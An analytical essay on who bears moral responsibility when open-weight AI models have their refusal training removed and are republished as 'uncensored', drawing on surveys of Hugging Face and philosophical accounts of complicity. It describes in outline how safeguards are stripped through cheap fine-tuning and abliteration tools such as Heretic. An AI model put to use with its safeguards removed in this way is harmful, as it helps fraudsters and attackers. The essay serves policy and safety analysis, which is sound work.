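# Moral responsibility along the open-model supply chain when safeguards are removed

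## The parties between a model's release and a harm

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. Other people can remove those refusals and republish the model, commonly under the label "uncensored". If someone then uses the uncensored version to do harm, a chain of people and companies has contributed, from the original developer to the person who typed the request. The moral question is how responsibility divides among them. Responsibility here includes both blame, the judgement that someone did wrong and should answer for it, and obligation, a duty to prevent, reduce or repair a harm. A party can have an obligation without deserving blame.

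### What people download

The core of a language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a piece by the US broadcaster NPR, compares the weights to a machine's knobs and dials because their values determine how the model turns an input into an output.

A developer sets the weights in stages. In the first and longest, the model learns grammar, facts and skills, including dangerous ones, from enormous quantities of text. Safety training comes later. In one common form, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers, including refusals of harmful requests, more likely. This does not erase what the model learned earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, meaning further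 training of an existing model, rarely alters the underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. The refusals come from a small adjustment to the same file that holds everything else, and anyone who has the file can adjust it again. Doing so takes very little computing power, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and every request passes through those machines, so it can filter requests, ban a customer or repair a weakness for all users at once. Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA warning that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" when other organisations hold the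 weights. O'Brien and colleagues also quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025 as saying that there is no way to roll back all the existing copies once the public can download the weights.

### Who does what along the chain

The original developer decides what goes into the training, how thoroughly to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and whether to release it. Before release, it can also test what a tampered copy could do. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company simulated an attacker by modifying copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It tested them for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and did not release them. After release, people can run a model on their own computers without an internet connection, and, as WXXI News explains, the developer cannot monitor what they ask. The developer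 can withdraw its official copy and build the next model differently, but neither step affects copies people already have.

Somebody also has to work out how to remove refusals, and that person may never touch the model that is later used in a crime. Some publishers of removal techniques are researchers who describe a method in a paper, and others are programmers who turn a method into software, such as Heretic, a free tool that automates the work. A general technique works on many models, including ones that do not exist yet, so its publisher cannot know where people will apply it. The publisher can see public interest in the code and take the code down, but readers keep what they have learned and other people may hold copies.

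The fine-tuner applies a technique to a particular model. Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with refusals; a company may only want a model that knows its products. People who remove refusals on purpose, however, know what they have taken out, can test the result before publishing it, and choose its name and description. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security firm, lists at least 1,055 accounts that published such models, 61% of which published only one. After publishing a model, a fine-tuner can usually see how often people download it, but not what they do with it. Deleting the model has a limited effect because others have often copied it by then.

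Repackagers do much of that copying. The original model often needs more memory than a home computer has, so a repackager stores each weight with fewer digits and converts the file into a format that ordinary software can open. The compressed model refuses requests about as often as the original. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a sample of compressed uncensored models answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

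Repackagers differ in how much they know about the models they release. The account Triangle104 selected models whose names or descriptions contained uncensoring keywords. Another, mradermacher, takes public requests and runs a partly automated pipeline. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs regards the uncensored ones among them as incidental. Any of the three can delete its own copies. Triangle104's profile and models have disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, since the survey. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's 936 repackaged models remain elsewhere, but it does not count them.

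Hugging Face is a model hub, a platform where users upload and download models. It has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), in which NVIDIA's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the company. A hub's operator can see the files, the accounts that upload them, the descriptions and the download counts. It can remove a model or gate it, which means requiring users to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they download. It can do this only on its own site. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms.

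A hosting provider runs a model on its own machines and sells or gives access to it. Of all the parties after the developer, it has the most control, because every request passes through its equipment. It can keep records, add filters, drop a customer or stop offering the model, and the change takes effect at once for everyone using the service. It can also choose to keep no records. For example, abliteration.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, advertises "zero retention by default" in *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. Such services were scarce in 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

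The application builder comes next, wrapping a model in a program with a purpose, such as a chatbot or a tool for testing network security. Bad intent often first becomes visible at this stage. The hacking tools in 10a Labs' sample are conventional programs built on models that other people had already modified, and their builders added the malicious part through instructions, connected tools and design. A builder who runs the program as an online service can monitor its use and shut it down, but loses both abilities by publishing the code for others to run themselves. Builders also control how much their customers learn about the earlier links in the supply chain. Lin and colleagues inferred from users' online discussions that Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had given two uncensored models new names that hid their origin.

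The end user makes the request and decides what to do with the answer. Only the user knows the purpose for certain, and the user can still stop when no earlier party can prevent the harm. Philosophers would usually describe a user who goes ahead as an intervening agent, someone whose free and informed act comes between another person's earlier act and the harm.

Real cases do not always involve eight separate parties. One person can download a model, remove its refusals and misuse it without publishing anything, so the only other parties are the developer, the technique's publisher and the hub. Venice.ai has two roles, because it sells access to uncensored models as a hosting provider and also commissioned an uncensored model from a prolific fine-tuner. On Hugging Face, though, the roles are mostly distinct. Only 24% of the accounts that remove refusals also repackage models, and 10a Labs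 observed no explicit coordination between the two groups. That makes it hard to treat the chain as a joint enterprise in which every member is responsible for the whole.

### How large the supply is

For a survey that appeared in September 2026, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages on which users store a model's files. GPT-5, a language model, classed 3,471 of them as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. The three repackaging accounts described above published 52% of the copies.

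The spread around this average is wide. One fine-tuner, huihui-ai, published 192 originals that other accounts turned into roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine per original. The number of new originals also rose, from about 89 a month before Heretic's release in late 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

The firm then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

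These numbers are less reliable than they look. A single language model did the classifying, no human checked its answers, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The counts are of repositories, so one model in several formats can be counted several times. The 25% figure needs the most caution because the firm's definition of "explicitly malicious" covers not only hacking, fraud and malware but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of erotic fiction. The sample contained 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 dedicated malware generators. Even if all of these were classed as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 applications in that category must have been something else.

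Lin and colleagues found a much lower proportion. Two security professionals manually reviewed GitHub projects and identified 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, about 6%, to be malicious, all in the categories of "not safe for work" role-play and storytelling, and considered most of the applications benign. The two studies' samples and definitions differ too much to use either figure to correct the other, but the gap is wide enough that the 25% should not be taken as a rate of criminal use.

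The researchers count 11,598 models, more than 10a Labs' count of originals, for two reasons. About three quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies, and the researchers include any model that lacks proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. The most popular model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with nearly 20 million downloads, never had any moderation mechanisms. This is a serious problem for using the count to assign blame, since a fine-tuner cannot be at fault for removing safeguards that a model never had.

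Sokhansanj looked at downloads and behaviour as well as numbers of models. His keyword search, which ran to September 2025, found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The five most popular accounts accounted for 60.6% of those downloads. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, and one person may download the same model many times. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the results probably included some models whose makers had aims other than removing refusals.

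He then put 50 prompts to 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. This is good evidence that the label "uncensored" is usually accurate. It is weaker evidence that the modified models are dangerous, because the list of "unsafe" requests drew on Chinese as well as European regulation. The list includes both a phishing script aimed at elderly people and a poem praising Tibetan independence.

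The surveys seem to disagree about how much repackaging matters. 10a Labs argues that it is the step that makes a model usable on a large scale, whereas Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1% of downloads to compressed files. His own figures cast doubt on that percentage. He credits mradermacher, who specializes in compressed copies, with 9.2 million downloads, but counts only 2.76 million for all files in GGUF, the most common compressed format. His labels probably missed many compressed files, which would mean that repackagers matter more than the 10.1% suggests.

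WXXI News reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is a common way to remove a model's refusals.

The three surveys measure the supply of uncensored models, and none traces one to an identified victim. Security researchers and police forces also use these models to simulate attacks. The evidence of misuse remains, in NPR's word, anecdotal. It includes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a forum user who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. Lin and colleagues also report 32 listings on underground forums that promote such models or explain how to use them. The limited evidence matters more for blame than for obligation, because people can be blamed only for harm that has happened, while a duty to take care can arise from risk alone.

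## When a person is responsible for harm that someone else commits

Blame, obligation and legal liability do not always go together. Legal liability concerns whom the law may punish or order to pay. Suppose a baker sells loaves containing slivers of glass that came in a sealed sack of flour, and no reasonable check would have found them. When a customer cuts his mouth, the baker is not to blame, but in many countries she is legally liable, because the law makes producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. Once she learns about the glass, she also has an obligation to warn everyone else who bought a loaf. If she keeps quiet, she becomes blameworthy for the injuries that follow, though not for the first one.

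According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability. Asking only who must pay leaves out other useful questions, such as what duties come with a person's role.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree about the details, but a common account sets four conditions for blame. The person must have helped cause the harm. He must have known that his conduct risked a harm of that kind, or have been at fault for not knowing. He must also have had control over what he did and a reasonable alternative.

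The knowledge condition also covers people who could have foreseen a risk but didn't. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) describes a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The worker may never have thought about vandals, but he is partly responsible because he was in a position to foresee the risk. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. The baker's ignorance is not culpable, because no reasonable effort would have corrected it.

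A person can control what they do without having a reasonable alternative. A bank teller who opens the vault for an armed robber controls his actions and knows what he is doing, but he isn't to blame because he could refuse only by risking his life.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, adds that a blameworthy act must show ill will, indifference or a lack of concern. This helps explain why blame comes in degrees. A worker who leaves the keys behind hoping a thief will find them shows a worse attitude than one who forgets them, even if the damage is the same.

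### When another person's choice comes in between

None of these conditions requires the blameworthy person to be the last to act. Many people still feel that blame weakens when it passes through someone else's decision, as if that person were, in Bazargan-Forward's comparison, a resistor in an electrical circuit. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made this idea precise in *Causation in the Law*. Their principle normally relieves the earlier person of criminal responsibility if the later person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, intends the harm or recklessly risks it, and is not working with the earlier person.

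The principle gives sensible results in everyday cases. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not responsible for a stabbing a year later. But the principle does not relieve someone who merely uses another person to cause harm. If a nurse injects a poison that a colleague has labelled as medicine, the colleague is still responsible, because the nurse did not know what she was injecting.

It is harder to say why a free choice should have this effect. Hart and Honoré relied on a theory in which people themselves, rather than earlier events, cause free actions, but Bazargan-Forward thinks other philosophers' criticisms are enough to reject that defence. In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that a human choice has any special power to reduce an earlier person's responsibility. His tentative explanation was that other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. If he is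 right, the intervening-agent principle is a rule of thumb that follows from the conditions of knowledge and control, and it stops applying when the earlier person can foresee what the later person will do.

A comparison with natural events supports him. Bazargan-Forward imagines a worker who forgets to lock the bulldozer's parking brake before a night of gales. The wind pushes the bulldozer backwards, and it damages property. This worker seems about as careless as the one who left the keys, although nobody else's choice contributed to the damage.

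Probability explains some of the remaining difference between the worker and the vandal. Suppose leaving the keys raises the chance of a joyride by 20 percentage points, and a joyride has a 50% chance of causing damage. The worker then raises the risk of damage by 10 percentage points, and the vandal raises it by 50. Bazargan-Forward accepts this reasoning but points out that the earlier act can be the riskier one. For example, someone might hand a dangerous machine to a group in which nearly everyone would cause a disaster, but the one skilful member takes it and has an unlucky accident.

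The principle fails most clearly when the earlier person knows the plan. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he is going to shoot his brother tonight and asks to borrow her rifle. She hands it over, and he kills his brother. Read literally, the principle relieves her of responsibility because he acted freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, and the two had no joint plan. Hardly anyone would accept that, since she knew what he would do, her rifle made it possible, and she could easily have refused. Hart and Honoré's word "normally" leaves room for such exceptions, and criminal law usually deals with them through separate rules on helping someone to commit a crime.

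Bazargan-Forward's other cases differ in how much the earlier person knows. One person lends a car to a friend who has said she will use it in an illegal street race. A gun seller only suspects that his customer has illicit purposes. Another man gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car window in a high-crime part of town, and someone picks up one of the guns and commits a murder. The gun owner knows of no plan and could not name the killer, yet he bears some responsibility because the result was predictable. A person who publishes a model for anyone to download is in a somewhat similar position. The comparison is harsh, though, because scattering guns in the street benefits nobody, and most models have plenty of legitimate users.

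Blomberg extends the argument to a case where the earlier person provides no weapon. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer fires a gun himself, again with an 80% chance of killing Mouzone. In both cases, Stringer performs a small action with his own body, intends the death, foresees roughly how it will happen and brings it about. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally blameworthy in both, although he would not be legally liable for the first killing in any legal system Blomberg knows of.

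One objection is that nobody can cause another person's free action. Blomberg replies that this would make ordinary life hard to explain, since asking a stranger for directions does seem to cause the stranger to answer. The reply is convincing, but the conclusion covers fewer people than it seems to, because Stringer intends the killing. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a reckless or negligent person can also be responsible for someone else's wrongdoing, though less than fully blameworthy for it. This lesser blame is usually the relevant kind for people who release or modify models, since most of them do not want anyone to commit fraud with them.

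There is also an argument for treating the later person as worse without reducing the earlier person's blame. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal wrongs both the owner of the damaged property and the worker, whom the vandal has made answerable for a harm he never wanted. The worker had no comparable power over the vandal, since he could offer an opportunity but could not make anyone take it. By the same reasoning, a fraudster who misuses a model wrongs a developer that carelessly released it but did not want it misused. Bazargan-Forward says that the murderer also wrongs the man who threw away his guns, but that the man would be a hypocrite to complain.

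### Taking part and contributing

The neighbour who lent the rifle was complicit in the shooting, although she did not shoot anyone. The philosopher Christopher Kutz explains complicity through participation. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, illustrates this with the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. A bomber's crew member could say that his own part did not change the number of people killed. Kutz still holds him accountable because he intentionally took part in what the group did, and participants are accountable "independently of the actual difference" they make. In Levine's account, this accountability calls for responses such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war. Someone who stayed home in Iowa has no such connection to the bombing.

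Kutz's principle would defeat the excuse that someone else would have done it, at least for people who join a common project. It applies less readily to people who act separately, because Kutz defines participation as intending to do one's part towards a collective end. Members of a forum who modify a model together to run scams participate in this sense. A developer that releases a general-purpose model does not, and neither does a repackager who has never heard of the scammers. This kind of complicity is therefore limited on Hugging Face, where fine-tuners and repackagers do not visibly coordinate.

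In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who cooperate in a wrong are instead co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong that is wholly in the past, are not complicit.

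Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the pair's 2013 book, gives examples of how people contribute to harm. A bank robber, the lookout and the getaway driver are all co-principals, because each has adopted the plan and carries out part of it. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to harm that others later do with it, but may not be blameworthy. Consultants who customize and install a biometric system so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. All three cases involve technical or practical help, but they differ in how closely the helper is tied to a particular wrongful plan.

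Among people who are merely complicit, the size of the contribution matters. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution, because the killing could not easily have happened without it. A back-up assassin who never fires is only potentially essential. A contribution also counts for more if it comes close to the harm in the chain of events, if the contributor cannot reverse it, or if the contributor helped to make the plan. Lepora and Goodin combine these considerations in a formula, which in simplified letters is:

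blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether he acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. B is the badness of the main wrong, C is the size of the contribution, and S is the extent to which he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. For the bank teller at gunpoint, R is zero, so the whole result is zero. For a supplier who knows about a crime and does not care whether it succeeds, S is zero, but he still bears some blame under the first part of the formula.

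The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Nobody has a scale for measuring its quantities, and its second part does not include C, so a person who shared the criminal's purpose but contributed nothing would receive a positive score. Lepora and Goodin do not count such a person as complicit, so a separate test of whether someone contributed has to come first. The checklist is still useful for comparing roles in the model supply chain. Publishing weights is usually remote from any particular crime but very hard to reverse, while a hosting provider is closer to the crime and can withdraw its help at once.

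Complicity is not always wrong. Slim's (2013) review of Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than 1,000 Jews from the Holocaust. Lepora and Goodin set the threshold for complicity low so that people recognize early that they need to justify their conduct. A developer could accept that its model had helped fraudsters and still argue that the benefits of releasing it justified the risk. Slim notes that some critics may find this approach too permissive, because a good enough result can excuse contributing to something terrible.

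### The problem of many hands

Assigning blame becomes harder as more people contribute to a harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argues that the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposes asking what each official caused and whether he or she acted voluntarily.

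His advice suits the model supply chain even better than it suits a government. A ministry has a minister in charge, but no one is in charge of all of the developer, the fine-tuner, the hub and the user, and they belong to no common organisation that could be held responsible for them all.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, revisit her argument for machine learning. One of her original examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or injured patients in six accidents. Teams of designers, engineers and programmers build such systems, which makes it hard to identify one person who caused a failure. Nissenbaum also identified three other barriers to accountability: developers treat software errors as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if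 it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Each barrier probably has an equivalent when safeguards are removed from open models. A developer may describe the removal as unavoidable, a user may blame the model for the harmful text, and a licence may disclaim all responsibility for what happens after release.

When many people contribute to a harm, investigators may be unable to discover who did what, for example because a service has renamed the model it uses. Even with perfect records, each person might have known too little to deserve much blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided in AI supply chains. Developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know best how they use a model but may be unaware of weaknesses that developers found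 earlier.

Better records would help with the evidence, and an obligation to pass on warnings could supply the missing knowledge, which records alone would not. If a developer found before release that tampered copies of its model were unusually good at some dangerous task and told the hubs, the hubs could no longer claim ignorance. The duty to warn would make later blame easier to assign and might prevent the harm.

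### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Zimmerman rejected the idea that each person bears less responsibility when another person shares it. Suppose a car owner knows that his brakes are failing. He pays a mechanic £50 for a false safety certificate, drives to work and kills a cyclist because he cannot stop.

If the owner had forged the certificate himself, he would have been the only person to blame, and we can call his blame 100%. When the mechanic supplies the certificate, the owner still knows the same facts, makes the same choice and kills the same cyclist, so his blame is still 100%. The mechanic is also to blame, because he knew about the brakes and could have refused. If he deserves 60% as much blame as the owner, their blame adds up to 160%.

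Forcing the total back to 100% would reduce the owner's share to 62.5%. He could then lower it further by bribing a second mechanic, which is absurd. The total can also be zero, for example if the brakes had failed because of a flaw that nobody could have detected.

Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided into shares that add up to 100%. If the cyclist's family lost £200,000, the owner and the mechanic should together pay the family that amount. People arguing about AI often confuse dividing compensation with dividing blame. A company that should pay only a tenth of the compensation may still deserve serious blame, and the guilt of the person who misused its model does not reduce its own.

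### Three principles for dividing responsibility

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility should go to whoever controlled the relevant choice. He holds model developers responsible for testing and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with drink-driving rules in the United States, where each rule applies to the person who controls a particular decision. States license bars and set alcohol limits for drivers, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. In the brakes case, the mechanic would be responsible for the certificate and the owner for driving.

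A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over them. If responsibility depended on control at the moment of harm, publishing would be a way to escape it, and a company that kept its model closed would bear more responsibility because it could still intervene. Buytaert can answer this objection because he counts the release itself as a decision that the developer controls. He accepts that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. That is a good answer, but it relies on more than control, because a fair judgement of a decision made months before the harm must also consider what the developer could have expected at the time.

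Another principle makes that question central. The more a party contributed to a harm, and the more clearly it could foresee the harm, the more responsibility it bears. On this view the mechanic is partly responsible for the cyclist's death as well as for the false certificate, because he could foresee a crash. Reed and colleagues propose a similar principle for regulation. They would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible.

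Under the idea of culpable ignorance, blame depends on what a careful party in the developer's position would have found out. This answers the objection that the principle rewards ignorance. The objection is that a developer that never tests what a tampered copy of its model can do will foresee less than one that does, and so seems to deserve less blame. OpenAI's tests on modified copies of gpt-oss-120b show that a large company can investigate this risk before release, though the same work may be too much to ask of a hobbyist. Culpable ignorance does not settle how specific the foresight must be, which is the main point of dispute about releasing models. It also does not settle whether a contribution counts for less when someone else would have made it anyway.

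*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a theory with the opposite starting point, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distributed moral responsibility. It deals with harms that arise from many small actions, each morally neutral in itself. By default, Floridi assigns full responsibility to every party that was causally relevant to the outcome, whatever each intended. The owner and the mechanic would both begin with full responsibility for the cyclist's death, and so would the honest dealer who sold the car years earlier with working brakes. Good reasons can override the default, so the dealer could then point out that he had no way of foreseeing the crash.

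Floridi's default does not divide a fixed total of responsibility, so nobody can escape it by pointing to the other people involved. It may seem unfair for the same reason. Happe and colleagues imagine someone who builds an automated security-testing tool with the best available safeguards. A user later replaces the tool's language model with a more capable one, which gets around those safeguards in a way that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Blaming the toolmaker would mean judging his decision by knowledge that did not exist when he made it.

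Floridi's defenders can reply that this is the kind of reason that overrides the default. Happe and colleagues agree that the toolmaker may keep some responsibility that comes with the role, even though the grounds for blaming him are weak. The reply makes the theory fairer, but it also brings its verdicts close to those of contribution and foresight. The remaining difference is who has to make the case. For example, RichardErkhov is a repackager whose uncensored models 10a Labs regards as incidental. Under contribution and foresight, a critic would have to show that the account's owner should have noticed them, whereas under Floridi's default, the owner would have to explain why checking was too much to expect.

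## Whether developers can foresee the removal of safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights may share responsibility for later harm if it could have expected someone to remove the safeguards and misuse the model, even though it does not know who will do so or how. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, defend this view for civilian AI that armies, militias and terrorists repurpose. In one of their cases, the defence contractor Palantir used a version of a language model from the research group EleutherAI to demonstrate a battlefield assistant, though they found no evidence that the model's makers had war in mind.

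Their argument can be extended to safeguards as follows:

1. People are at least partly responsible for outcomes of their actions that they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended or actually foresaw them.
2. A developer that publishes the weights of a capable model can reasonably foresee that someone will remove its safeguards and use the result to do harm.
3. The developer is therefore partly responsible for that harm, unless it has a good answer.
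4. Steps that make the harm less likely can reduce this responsibility or cancel it.
5. A developer that publishes the weights without taking reasonable steps therefore remains partly responsible.

The first premise is the idea behind culpable ignorance. In Trusilo and Danks's example, someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

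The fourth premise needs some adjustment for open models. Trusilo and Danks recommend testing what novices and experts can do with a system, hiding marks of its origin in its weights and outputs, and monitoring and reporting misuse. In their example, a company finds its own mark in election disinformation, then changes the model or restricts access to it. A developer can't do either to copies already downloaded. The marks would still help investigators, but most of the prevention has to happen before release, when the developer can rely only on foresight.

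Two free choices also stand between the release and the harm, because someone has to remove the safeguards before anyone can misuse the modified model. The first choice matters little if someone is almost certain to make it. If there is a 99% chance that someone will remove the safeguards, and a 30% chance that someone will then use the modified model to do serious harm, the chance of both is 29.7%.

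The second premise therefore depends on separate predictions that someone will remove the safeguards and that someone will use the modified model to do harm. If the developer is to choose sensible precautions, it also depends on predicting the kind of harm. The evidence is stronger for some of these predictions than for others.

### Will someone remove the safeguards?

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its paper described the model's safety training in detail but did not discuss people deliberately undoing it. That October, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) pointed out this gap and showed that the safety training of the largest version could be undone for less than $200. Another paper from the same month, by Qi and colleagues, found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI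 Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) criticized a proposed European law under which, in the researchers' view, only the unknown person who modified a model would be liable if a terrorist used it to start a pandemic. They thought that sparing the original developer might have been reasonable before it became clear how easily people could modify large models, but no longer was. This argument is also convincing when applied to moral responsibility, at least for what developers should know, because a careful developer would have read the findings after October 2023.

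Llama 2 is a harder case. Meta released it three months before the $200 result, so blaming the company could amount to what Happe and colleagues call "backdating accountability". But Meta knew that people would fine-tune Llama 2, since that was a large part of its appeal. It had also used fine-tuning to install the refusals, so it could have asked whether the same process would remove them.

A 2024 report by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, accepted that releasing a model's weights would lead to customization beyond the developer's original scope. The agency still concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks.

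Later statements are blunter. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that people could remove safeguards "quickly and cheaply". OpenAI's researchers explained in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that adversaries could disable some of the safety behaviour of OpenAI's model. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a Chinese model's resistance to cleverly worded prompts, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

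Google described abliteration as "a known technical challenge facing all open models" in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a report that first appeared in the Financial Times. This is the most telling statement for assigning blame, because Google cannot plead ignorance of a problem it calls known. The same report quotes the creator of Heretic as saying that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

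Removal is also the usual outcome for well-known models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covers ten models, and other people had already published copies without refusals for nine of them. The paper's author then published modified versions of the tenth, OLMo-2-32B. These ten were not a random sample, and attention is concentrated on a few model families. 10a Labs found that Llama, Gemma and Mistral accounted for 84% of the Western entries in its survey whose original model it could identify, and Alibaba's Qwen family made up 80% of the Chinese ones. The developer of a popular model can be about as sure that someone will remove its safeguards as the publisher of a bestseller can be that someone will pirate it, but the developer of an obscure model can be much less sure.

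Researchers are trying to build models that resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of such defences against real attacks as uncertain. Until someone demonstrates a lasting defence, a developer should assume that others will remove its model's refusals after release.

### Will someone use the result to do harm?

The evidence here is less direct, because the surveys of uncensored models did not trace any of them to an identified victim. But Lin and colleagues report that some of the erotic role-play produced with uncensored models involves child sexual abuse material. Producing that material may itself be a serious wrong, even without evidence of later harm.

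Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that his organization has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures are good evidence that violent people use AI. But because they do not show how many of the tools were uncensored models, and ordinary chatbots have also helped people plan violence, they are weak evidence about how much harm comes from removing safeguards.

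Some harm is easier to predict when a model has many users. By May 2026, people had downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times, according to its creator. If one download in 100,000 contributed to a crime, that would be 130 crimes. This rate is hypothetical, and one person can download many models, but the rate would have to be extremely low for no crimes to result. A developer can therefore be confident that a popular model will contribute to some harm after its safeguards are removed, but cannot predict how much.

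### What kind of harm will it be?

Fraud, malicious code and abusive sexual content are easy to predict because people already use or advertise uncensored models for them. Whether developers can foresee misuse for mass-casualty weapons is much more disputed. Leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, but such an attack could still be improbable.

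Hadley's organization tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests related to terrorism. It compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. The two uncensored models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of all the requests. These results show that removing refusals makes dangerous answers much easier to get, but not that a terrorist could carry out the instructions, which is often the harder part.

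Hadley discusses an article by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who argue that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. He agrees with most of this, but replies that an uncensored model on a private computer fits that description very well. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to try such models, but less reason to expect the models to make their attacks deadlier.

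Developers disagree with some of the sceptics in practice. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that early tests of other open models suggest the threat may be smaller than feared.

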